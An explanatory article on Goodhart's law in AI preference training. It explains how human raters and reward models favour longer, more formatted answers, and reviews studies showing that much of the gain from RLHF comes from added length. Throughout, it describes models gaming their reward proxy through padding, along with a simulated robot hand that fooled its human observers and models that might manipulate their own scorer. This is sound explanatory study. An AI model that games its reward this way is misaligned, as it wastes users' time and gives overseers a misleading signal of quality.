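# Goodhart's law and human proxies for quality: length and formatting in AI answers

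## What is Goodhart's law, and how do models learn from human judgements?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working as a measure once people use it as a goal. This can happen when AI chatbots are trained on human judgements. Suppose a rater compares two correct answers to a question about how vaccines work, one of 80 words and one of 200, and picks the longer one, perhaps because it looks more thorough. That choice does no harm by itself, but the chatbot's developer collects many thousands of such choices and trains a language model to write the kind of answer that wins. If long answers have won more often than their content deserved, the model learns to write at length for everybody, including people who need only one sentence.

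The company's target is an answer that is correct and useful to its reader. Nobody can check that directly for millions of answers, so the company uses the rater's pick as a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to observe. The rater may in turn rely on a surface feature, a property visible without judging the content, such as word count or the number of bullet points. This is often reasonable, since long answers often contain more information, but problems start when training optimizes strongly for the proxy.

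### The law and its wording

Goodhart's law is best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply because it had tracked incomes and prices, but the relationship soon stopped holding. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", a wording that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in a note to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the best-known version through Keith Hoskin, who reformulated the remark in 1996, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. Strathern's wording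 appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

Neither wording explains why this happens or how bad it gets. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. The result applies loosely to length. If padding can only slightly inflate an answer's score, pursuing a higher score wastes effort. If it greatly inflates the scores of a few answers, the highest scores will mostly belong to those answers, and a hard enough search will find them.

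### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the problem using a true goal, G, and a metric, M, that stands in for it. Someone who cannot see G keeps only the cases where M is above some threshold, and raising that threshold increases the selection pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure breaks the statistical link between M and G. Answer length can illustrate each of the four variants they distinguish.

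In regressional Goodhart the metric is simply the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, and anyone who selects for a high M selects for lucky noise along with real merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate need not be the best player. In the same way, some answers are long because they contain more and others because their writer repeats every point, and whoever picks the longest gets some of each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the shortfall for a simple case in which quality and noise are independent and normally distributed:

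expected gain in quality = gain in proxy × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, half of every apparent improvement is real. That is disappointing, but quality still rises whenever the proxy does.

Extremal Goodhart does more damage. It happens when optimisation pushes a metric into a range where nobody has checked whether it still tracks quality. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. Suppose longer answers were always better in the data a scoring model learned from. The model then gives higher marks to longer answers without limit, although at some point extra words stop helping. If raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words, an answer of 1,500 words lies outside anything they judged. The cause may be an over-simple rule, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or a real change in the situation, as when a reader who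 is happy with three paragraphs gives up on ten. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments they had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Causal Goodhart can occur even at normal lengths. Length and quality may be correlated only because something else causes both. For example, a writer with a lot of information to convey may write an answer that is both longer and better. In that case, stretching an 80-word answer to 200 words increases its length without improving its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them, though the pupils have learned nothing more.

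The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. A developer who knows that voters on a public leaderboard like long answers can tune a model for length to climb it. Manheim and Garrabrant group this behaviour with the "cobra effect", named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A model might also manipulate its own scorer on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

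The variants often occur together and take some work to tell apart. Gao and colleagues used a large scoring model in place of human raters, trained smaller scoring models on its verdicts, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The large model's score for those answers first rose and then fell. Simple regressional Goodhart cannot produce a fall, and they attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart. The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Stopping optimisation early, or asking raters to judge some very long answers, helps against an extremal failure, while exposing a causal failure requires comparing answers that say the same thing at different lengths.

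### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it helpful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, with only this training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the protection of new plant varieties.

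The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers, often written by people, and train the model to imitate them. Good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone have no single correct example to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book.

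So the next step is to collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the answer the rater preferred. Training on these pairs is called preference training, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. It was more up to date, more cautious and much longer, and the label doesn't show which of these differences mattered to the rater.

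Labels lose information in other ways too. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still be incorrect. Many raters also record how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

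P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score.

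A reward model supplies these scores. It is usually a language model whose final layer now puts out a single number instead of a next word. Developers show it one preference pair after another and adjust it to reduce the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Putting a pair in the right order by two points costs 0.13, and putting it in the wrong order by two points costs 2.13. Quality does not appear anywhere in this expression. Any feature that helps to predict the raters' picks lowers the loss, and length is among the easiest features to pick up.

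Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If this ran unchecked, the policy could drift far from sensible writing and exploit mistakes in the reward model. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The policy is to maximise

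average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of log(policy probability / reference probability). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when the policy favours answers that the reference model would hardly ever give.

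This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Put the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term, and for any prompt the whole objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, only when the policy π equals π*.

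The best policy reweights the reference model's answer probabilities by reward. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds, and an answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero probability, however high its reward. The smaller β is, the further the reward moves the policy from the reference model. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This is one way training can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency.

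Real training runs only approximate this solution, and β protects quality less than one might hope. Lambert says the KL penalty was still the most popular safeguard in 2026. Yet when Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the effect was much like stopping training earlier. At a given distance from the starting model, quality was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn the result may be sensitive to their settings. This makes sense because the penalty depends only on distance, so it penalizes a useful departure from the reference model as much as an equally improbable piece of padding.

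Three other methods come up constantly in research on length and formatting.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both.

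Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for a high reward-model score, so this method can also lead to over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising after the target has stopped improving.

An LLM judge is a language model that does the rater's job. It receives instructions, a prompt and two answers, and returns a verdict. Developers use judges both to label preference pairs and to rank finished models. Lambert reprints the judge's instructions for MT-Bench, a test of chat models. They include an order not to let the length of the answers influence the verdict, so the designers evidently expected that it might.

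### Where the proxies enter

This process uses two proxies. The rater's judgement stands in for the quality of the answer, and the reward model stands in for the rater's judgement.

Gao and colleagues distinguish the two gaps and say that their experiments measure only the gap between the reward model and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people really want. To illustrate the second gap, they cite a simulated robot hand from 2017 that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching approved. Lambert adds that a paid rater in a controlled setting may not want what an ordinary user wants.

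A bias toward length can come from the raters' judgements or from what the reward model learns from them, and the remedy depends on which. If raters favour long answers beyond what the content justifies, even a reward model that predicts their judgements perfectly will reproduce the bias, and more labels of the same kind will only make it do so more accurately. If raters care only about content, but the better answers in their sample happened to be longer, the reward model may still credit length. More varied comparisons could correct this. DPO does not avoid either problem, because the policy itself serves as the reward model. Using an LLM as the judge replaces the raters' tendencies with those of another model.

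Two answers that Lambert prints from Tülu 3, a family of open models, show the combined result. Both explain what RLHF is, and both come from versions of the same base model. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version also trained with DPO wrote a longer answer with numbered lists, bold headings and separate sections on applications and challenges, even though its developers had used a form of DPO that controls for length. Lambert judges that the two answers contain similar information.

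## Why do people take length and layout as signs of quality?

To judge which of two answers about vaccines is better, a rater has to check whether each one is correct, leaves out anything important and suits the person who asked. That could take an hour, while seeing which answer is longer or has headings takes about a second. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing the switch. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named this attribute substitution in 2002.

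In one survey, researchers asked students how happy they were and then how many dates they had been on in the past month, and the two answers were almost unrelated. When the question about dates came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. With a definite number already in mind, the students seem to have used it to judge their happiness, which is much vaguer.

On Kahneman and Frederick's account, substitution happens when the quality in question is hard to assess, a related one comes readily to mind, and slower, more deliberate thinking does not correct the result. Length fits this description well, since readers can see which of two answers is longer without counting words. Layout probably works in a similar way. Before reading a sentence, the reader can see from a numbered list that an answer makes seven points, and headings for causes, symptoms and treatment suggest that it covers all three.

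The theory leaves open when people will rely on such signs. Psychologists who study persuasion were working on this question long before chatbots existed.

### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read either three or nine arguments for introducing a comprehensive examination at their university. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the examination would start either the next year, when it would affect the students, or ten years later, when it would not. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) reprints examples of both kinds of argument. A strong one was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the examinations. A weak one compared testing graduate students but not undergraduates to racial discrimination.

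Students with nothing at stake, because the examination was ten years away, found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Nine weak arguments even persuaded them more than three strong ones. Students who expected to sit the examination read more carefully. For them, as Catapano explains in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023), more arguments helped a strong case and hurt a weak one. Petty and Cacioppo concluded that people examine arguments closely when they have both the motivation and the ability, and rely more on simple cues as either declines. A rater who will never act on an answer is in much the same position as the students with nothing at stake.

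This result is less secure than its fame suggests. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes an attempt to make students care more by letting them vote on the questions in their own final exam. Nine arguments had no significant overall advantage over three, though the arguments were of only moderate quality. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) had earlier reported something like the reverse of the famous result. Readers who expected to discuss a topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. The number of arguments made no difference to readers who did not expect to discuss it, but they were swayed by how likable the writer seemed.

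These findings may be compatible. An inattentive reader relies on whichever cue is easiest to use, and in Chaiken's experiment that was the writer's personality. Raters usually compare AI answers without knowing which model wrote them, so they can't go by how likable the author is, and length and layout are among the most obvious cues left.

Readers who care about a topic can still judge a text by its length if they know too little to check its claims. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested this with 120 psychology students. The students had two minutes to list facts about protecting the environment and two more to list things they had done that were relevant to it. The researchers then split them into three groups by the number of items listed. A week or two later, each student read an interview in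 which a supposed biology student gave three arguments against environmental protection. The arguments were either strong, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, relying on, for example, the opinion of a friend's father. The long versions of the arguments averaged about 160 words and the short versions about 75, but both contained essentially the same information.

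The students then gave their own opinions on a 15-point scale, where a higher number means the student had moved closer to the speaker's view. The table shows the averages, adjusted for what the students thought beforehand.

| Items the reader had listed | Strong case, long | Strong case, short | Weak case, long | Weak case, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest (39 students) | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
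| Middle (41 students) | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| Most (40 students) | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Extra words shifted the least knowledgeable readers' responses by well over a point on average, but barely changed those of the most knowledgeable. The effect of length was statistically significant among the least knowledgeable readers, but the direct test of whether it affected them more than the others was not. Each average came from 8 to 14 students, so the evidence is only suggestive.

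The least knowledgeable readers in the experiment could still tell good arguments from bad ones. When Wood and colleagues asked how sound the case was, these readers gave the strong version about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak version about 6.4, much as everyone else did. Yet the difference hardly affected their opinions, and if anything the weak case moved them more. A rater might likewise recognize, when asked directly, that an answer is poorly supported, and still prefer it overall.

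Long messages also made the speaker seem more expert, and Catapano found that sending many messages had the same effect. In an experiment with 369 people, a social media user who gave nine reasons to buy a brand of iced coffee seemed more knowledgeable than one who gave three, but also more biased, as though they might have a hidden motive. The two impressions largely cancelled out. People liked the coffee slightly more after nine reasons but were no more interested in trying it. In a later experiment with restaurant reviews, a second positive review from the same person was enough to make the reviewer seem both more knowledgeable and more biased. This kind of suspicion probably does less to restrain a preference for long AI answers, because someone who asks how to sort a list in Python has little reason to suspect the chatbot of a hidden motive.

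### Essay grading

In the 1960s, Ellis Page, an educational psychologist and former English teacher, developed Project Essay Grade, a program that scored essays by their surface features. He called the intrinsic qualities of an essay, such as fluency and diction, "trins", and measurable approximations of them "proxes". Computers of the time could not judge fluency, so the program used proxes such as word count.

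Page had human judges mark a set of essays. The program counted the proxes in each one, and a statistical technique called multiple regression found the weights that best predicted the judges' marks:

predicted mark = a + b₁ × (number of words) + b₂ × (number of commas) + …

The program then used these weights to mark new essays. Page reported that its marks agreed with a human judge's about as well as the judges agreed with one another. A modern reward model does much the same job, although it learns its own features and nobody lists them.

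Page's choice of the word "prox" suggests he knew that commas don't in themselves make an essay good. The weights worked because the students had written their essays without knowing how the program would mark them. Good writers tended to use more words and more complex sentences, so the counts were evidence of good writing. A student who learned the formula could have added words and commas without writing any better.

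In 2005 Les Perelman, who directed a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the graded sample essays that the College Board had published for the new essay section of the SAT, an American college admissions test. He found a strong link between the essays' length and the marks human graders gave them. He told the *New York Times* that anyone who graded these essays by length, without reading them, would be right more than 90% of the time. According to the newspaper, graders were supposed to read each essay once, in two to three minutes, and did not take off marks for factual mistakes.

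The correlation doesn't prove that the graders were rewarding length. Able students can write more in the time allowed, and an examining board tends to choose clear-cut cases as samples, which makes any pattern look stronger. Perelman's later results with automated graders are harder to explain in these ways. He and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turned a few keywords into long, grammatical nonsense, and commercial grading software gave these essays high marks that their content could not have earned.

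### What readers of AI answers overlook

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. That version ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker at programming than those of 2026, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer and other references. They found mistakes in 52% of the answers and unnecessary material in 77%. ChatGPT often repeated what the question or an earlier part of the answer had said. In other cases it added long definitions or went off topic.

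They then watched 12 programmers, nearly all of them students, compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, for roughly 60 comparisons in all. Participants read and rated each answer in turn, then chose between them. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code. The researchers had picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly.

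Participants preferred the ChatGPT answer 35% of the time and overlooked its mistakes 39% of the time. Asked why they had chosen answers that turned out to be wrong, they said the answers were comprehensive and well written. Layout can't have contributed much, because both answers appeared in the same font, text size and code style. Participants chose the human answer more often, so the study is not evidence that thoroughness and polish usually outweigh accuracy. It does show that competent people can miss errors in well-written text even when they have the means to check, though twelve participants are too few to show how common this is.

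Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, looked more directly at length. They asked people how likely an AI's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct, and compared this with the model's confidence. They call the difference the calibration gap. If the model's confidence in an answer is 60% and the reader's is 85%, the gap is 25 percentage points. They also measured how well people and models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

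People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, people estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they were evidently willing to doubt an answer when the wording gave them reason to.

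The experiment measured confidence, not preference, and a reader can trust a long answer and still find it tedious. But raters are normally instructed to value accuracy, so a rater who believes the longer answer is more likely to be right will choose it, believing that this follows the instructions.

### How rating work encourages the habit

Raters often lack the time or knowledge to judge answers carefully. Checking a medical or legal answer can take far longer than reading it, and a rater with a queue of comparisons may have only a few minutes for each. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study knew their subject and had about four minutes per question, but they still missed many errors. A rater with no training in the subject is closer to the least knowledgeable readers in Wood and colleagues' experiment. A rater who checks none of the facts gives a long answer credit for every claim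 that sounds right.

Showing answers side by side may add to the effect. Weaver and colleagues gave 34 smokers one of two lists of reasons to quit. One was a government agency's list of ten, which included better-smelling clothes, and the other had only the two strongest of those ten. Smokers who saw the short list felt more inclined to quit (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for the full list). The researchers think that readers average the reasons they see, so weaker ones dilute the strong ones. They then showed both lists to 34 other people and asked which would make the better campaign, and 88% chose the list of ten.

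The second group was doing something close to a rater's job. They saw both versions and chose on behalf of someone else, whereas each smoker saw one list and thought about their own life. When a rater compares two answers, anything that appears only in the longer one can look like an omission from the shorter. The person who later receives just one answer won't make that comparison. However, Weaver and colleagues also asked the second group to think like campaign designers, and that instruction may explain the difference between the groups.

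The way raters are asked to choose can matter too. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, shows several of the screens on which people record preferences. One displays two ChatGPT answers that are very close in content. A rater who cannot tell which of two answers is better on substance may choose by a visible difference such as length. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, let them declare a tie. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models had no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer even when neither seemed better.

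Lambert illustrates what a ranking is with two answers about the capital of France. One is just "Paris." The other adds that Paris has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and the rater prefers it. Lambert made up the example, so it is not evidence of what raters do. Still, the choice seems quite natural, and it is easy to forget that someone who asked only for the name of the capital needed one word.

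Every unnecessary sentence takes an ordinary user time to read, and it can be a nuisance on a phone in the middle of another task. A rater, however, has to read both answers before choosing, so picking the shorter one saves no time. A rater who skims to finish faster relies even more on surface features. Either way, the rater's label leaves out most of the time and annoyance that the extra length would cause a user.

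Laboratories could offset some of this with good instructions, for instance by telling raters to penalise padding or to imagine themselves as the person who asked. Outsiders can rarely check whether they do because, as Lambert notes, laboratories and their contractors agree on detailed guidelines for each task but normally keep them private. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, are a rare exception and include pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert leaves open whether raters follow such instructions or their own values.

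The importance of each of these conditions is therefore uncertain. The evidence for them comes largely from persuasion experiments, in which people read arguments and changed their minds, rather than from experiments that gave raters more time or hid one of the two answers. It is easier to establish how often raters pick the longer answer, and researchers have measured this in several collections of preference pairs.

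### Why the habit usually makes sense

It can be reasonable to treat length as a sign of quality. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn the rule "length implies strength" from experience, because strong cases do tend to come with longer, more detailed arguments. Someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, and someone who doesn't care stops early. A long, orderly letter from a stranger is therefore fair evidence that the writer took some trouble over it. Layout can be similar evidence, since a person usually has to understand a subject before dividing it sensibly under headings.

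A small calculation shows how useful the sign can be, and how it loses its value. Suppose half of all writers know their subject. Of those who do, 60% write a long answer, and of those who don't, 20% do. A reader who sees a long answer can then work out the chance that its writer knows the subject:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Checking the length has raised the reader's estimate from 50% to 75% with almost no effort. Now suppose everyone learns that readers favor long answers, and 90% of both groups write them. The same calculation then gives 50%, the same as the reader's estimate before checking. The rule no longer works, and the reader may have no way of noticing.

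Length is a useful sign of quality only as long as writers with little to say find it harder to produce. That is roughly true of people, who get tired and have other things to do. A language model can produce another three paragraphs on almost any subject within seconds, whether or not it has anything to add. Kabir and colleagues' figures suggest that this difference was already visible in 2023. The human answers varied widely in length, averaging 214 tokens with a standard deviation of 246, while ChatGPT's averaged 266 tokens with a standard deviation of only 88. Because ChatGPT wrote a fairly similar amount whatever the question, readers could infer little from the length of any one answer. The researchers found irrelevant material more often in answers where ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, so some of the extra length in those answers came from the misunderstanding.

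## How much of the gain from preference training was just length?

In 2020 OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using people's comparisons of summaries as the training signal. About 70% of the time, labelers preferred the summaries from its 6.7-billion-parameter model to the ones the posters had written themselves. The model's summaries were also longer, so in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fitted a regression that predicted each choice from the model that wrote the summary and the ratio of the two lengths. They estimated that at equal length, labelers would prefer the model's summaries about 65% of the time.

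A model that was no better than the human authors would win half the time, so this model's lead was 20 points, and length explains about 5 of them. Length also explains roughly a third of its lead over a model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the work, calls the effect "a minority of our gains". By the end of training, though, the models were writing the longest summaries allowed.

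The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

For its next summarisation project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI changed the question it asked labelers. They had to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and say which one used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the quality they reported. The instruction probably helped, but the project also capped summaries at 128 to 384 tokens, which limited how much length could matter.

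### Three sets of preferences

In the following years, several groups noticed that preference training made chatbots' answers longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the apparent improvement the added length could explain. They used Llama-7B, a small open model that is very weak by 2026 standards, and three sets of preference pairs with labels from different sources.

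WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, labeled by human raters. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, and the answer with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, labeled without human comparison. A language model wrote the two replies in each pair under different instructions, one of which might ask it to be unhelpful, and those instructions determine which reply is labeled as preferred.

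A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Guessing would get 50%, so the imbalance toward longer answers is modest. But the seven-billion-parameter reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT agreed with only 61.5% of the labels, about six points more than the length rule. The reward models did better on Stack (70%) and RLCD (80%).

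We can't tell from these shares whether anyone favoured length for its own sake, because better answers are often longer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case, because the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. People chose the output designed to be better 66.9% of the time. That share is higher than in any of Singhal and colleagues' collections, but it would be much the same if the judges had cared only about quality.

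Singhal and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO against each reward model. They compared each policy with the supervised model it started from on 500 prompts, using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 LLM judges built on OpenAI's models of the time. The trained policies won 58% of the comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. They also wrote longer answers. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, close to the researchers' limit of 256.

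### Comparing answers of the same length

To find out where the extra reward came from, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide. Within each band they compared the average reward before and after PPO, and then they averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

non-length reward gain = Σ (share of answers in band) × (mean reward after PPO − mean reward before PPO)

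Suppose a reward model scores every 100-token answer 0 and every 200-token answer 1, and training lengthens the policy's answers from 100 tokens to 200. The average reward rises by 1 point, but answers of any given length score the same as before, so all of the gain comes from length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
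| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Gain within bands as a share of the total | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Almost all of the gain on WebGPT came from moving to longer answers. That estimate is uncertain because the answers before and after PPO had few lengths in common, and they can only be compared in length bands that contain both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15% on WebGPT and fell to 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on both. On Stack, that share stayed at a little over half. The supervised model there already wrote answers close to the length limit, so PPO had less to gain by lengthening them.

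The measure covers only the reward model's scores, and a longer answer may deserve a higher score. One of the WebGPT prompts is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards it correctly picked the iron and aluminium nails, and explained in well over a hundred words why a magnet would not sort glass, cups, or sand and salt. The score for that answer doesn't show how much came from the correct choice and how much from the explanation. Another prompt asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The original one-sentence answer became a long paragraph, and it's hard to see what a reader gained from the added discussion of medical conditions, lifestyle changes, and whether anything prevents people from getting up.

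### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues next threw out the learned reward model and ran PPO with a reward that ignored everything except the number of tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

They set the target length L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A WebGPT answer of 156 tokens earns the full point, and one of 78 tokens earns half. For comparison, they also ran this version without the KL penalty, and separately drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the supervised model, with the mean length in tokens in brackets.

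| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the first two rows are practically the same. Using thousands of preference labels gave no visible advantage over a formula that doesn't take the answer's content into account.

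The policies learned to do more than write longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than ordinary supervised answers, while the policy trained with the length reward beat them with an average of 118 tokens. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made answers much longer and eliminated nearly all of the advantage. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty steers the policy toward better text. Repetitive filler incurs a large penalty, so the policy may reach the target length with the least penalty by writing something more descriptive.

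This explanation is plausible but incomplete. At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so a policy rewarded only for length would give that model's longer answers more often. Picking the longest of eight answers has a similar effect, but it brought no clear benefit on WebGPT or RLCD. The real training run must also have changed the answers in some other way, which the experiment doesn't identify.

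On Stack, by contrast, every method that brought answers to about 250 tokens won between 57% and 59% of comparisons, whether or not it used a reward model or a KL penalty. By the reward model's scores, PPO's gain apart from length was larger on Stack than on the other datasets, but the judges' preferences evidently reflected little of that gain.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have been biased toward length, and they had no human raters to check against. Later evidence makes this concern more serious. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs that exaggerated one feature at a time and showed them to people and to LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the five features tested, length and vagueness produced the largest disagreements between the judges and the human majority. If AlpacaFarm's older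 judges had the same bias toward length, it would have inflated the win rates of both PPO versions. The bias is less likely to explain the whole WebGPT result, because the policy with the length reward did about as well as ordinary PPO while using half as many tokens.

### How the reward models came to depend on length

The human labellers in WebGPT favoured the longer answer only slightly, but the reward model trained on their labels favoured it heavily. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

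To see how this came about, the researchers trained the reward models for five passes through the data and recorded the margin r(chosen) − r(rejected) for every pair after the first pass. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from most pairs. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs with a large positive margin, and overwhelmingly the shorter one in pairs with a large negative margin, where the model strongly preferred the rejected answer.

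The reward models were confident mainly when they could apply the length rule, and they applied it even where it failed. Singhal and colleagues think the models learned the rule from a fairly small set of easy pairs, and that the other pairs were too hard or too noisy for them to learn anything else. Using a 13-billion-parameter model made the reward models only slightly more accurate. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

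By contrast, scores from a reward model trained to recognise harmless answers had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against that model did not make answers longer. This makes sense, because a short refusal is often the safest reply. Preference training can therefore make answers longer or shorter, depending on what the labels reward.

### What happened when they tried to stop it

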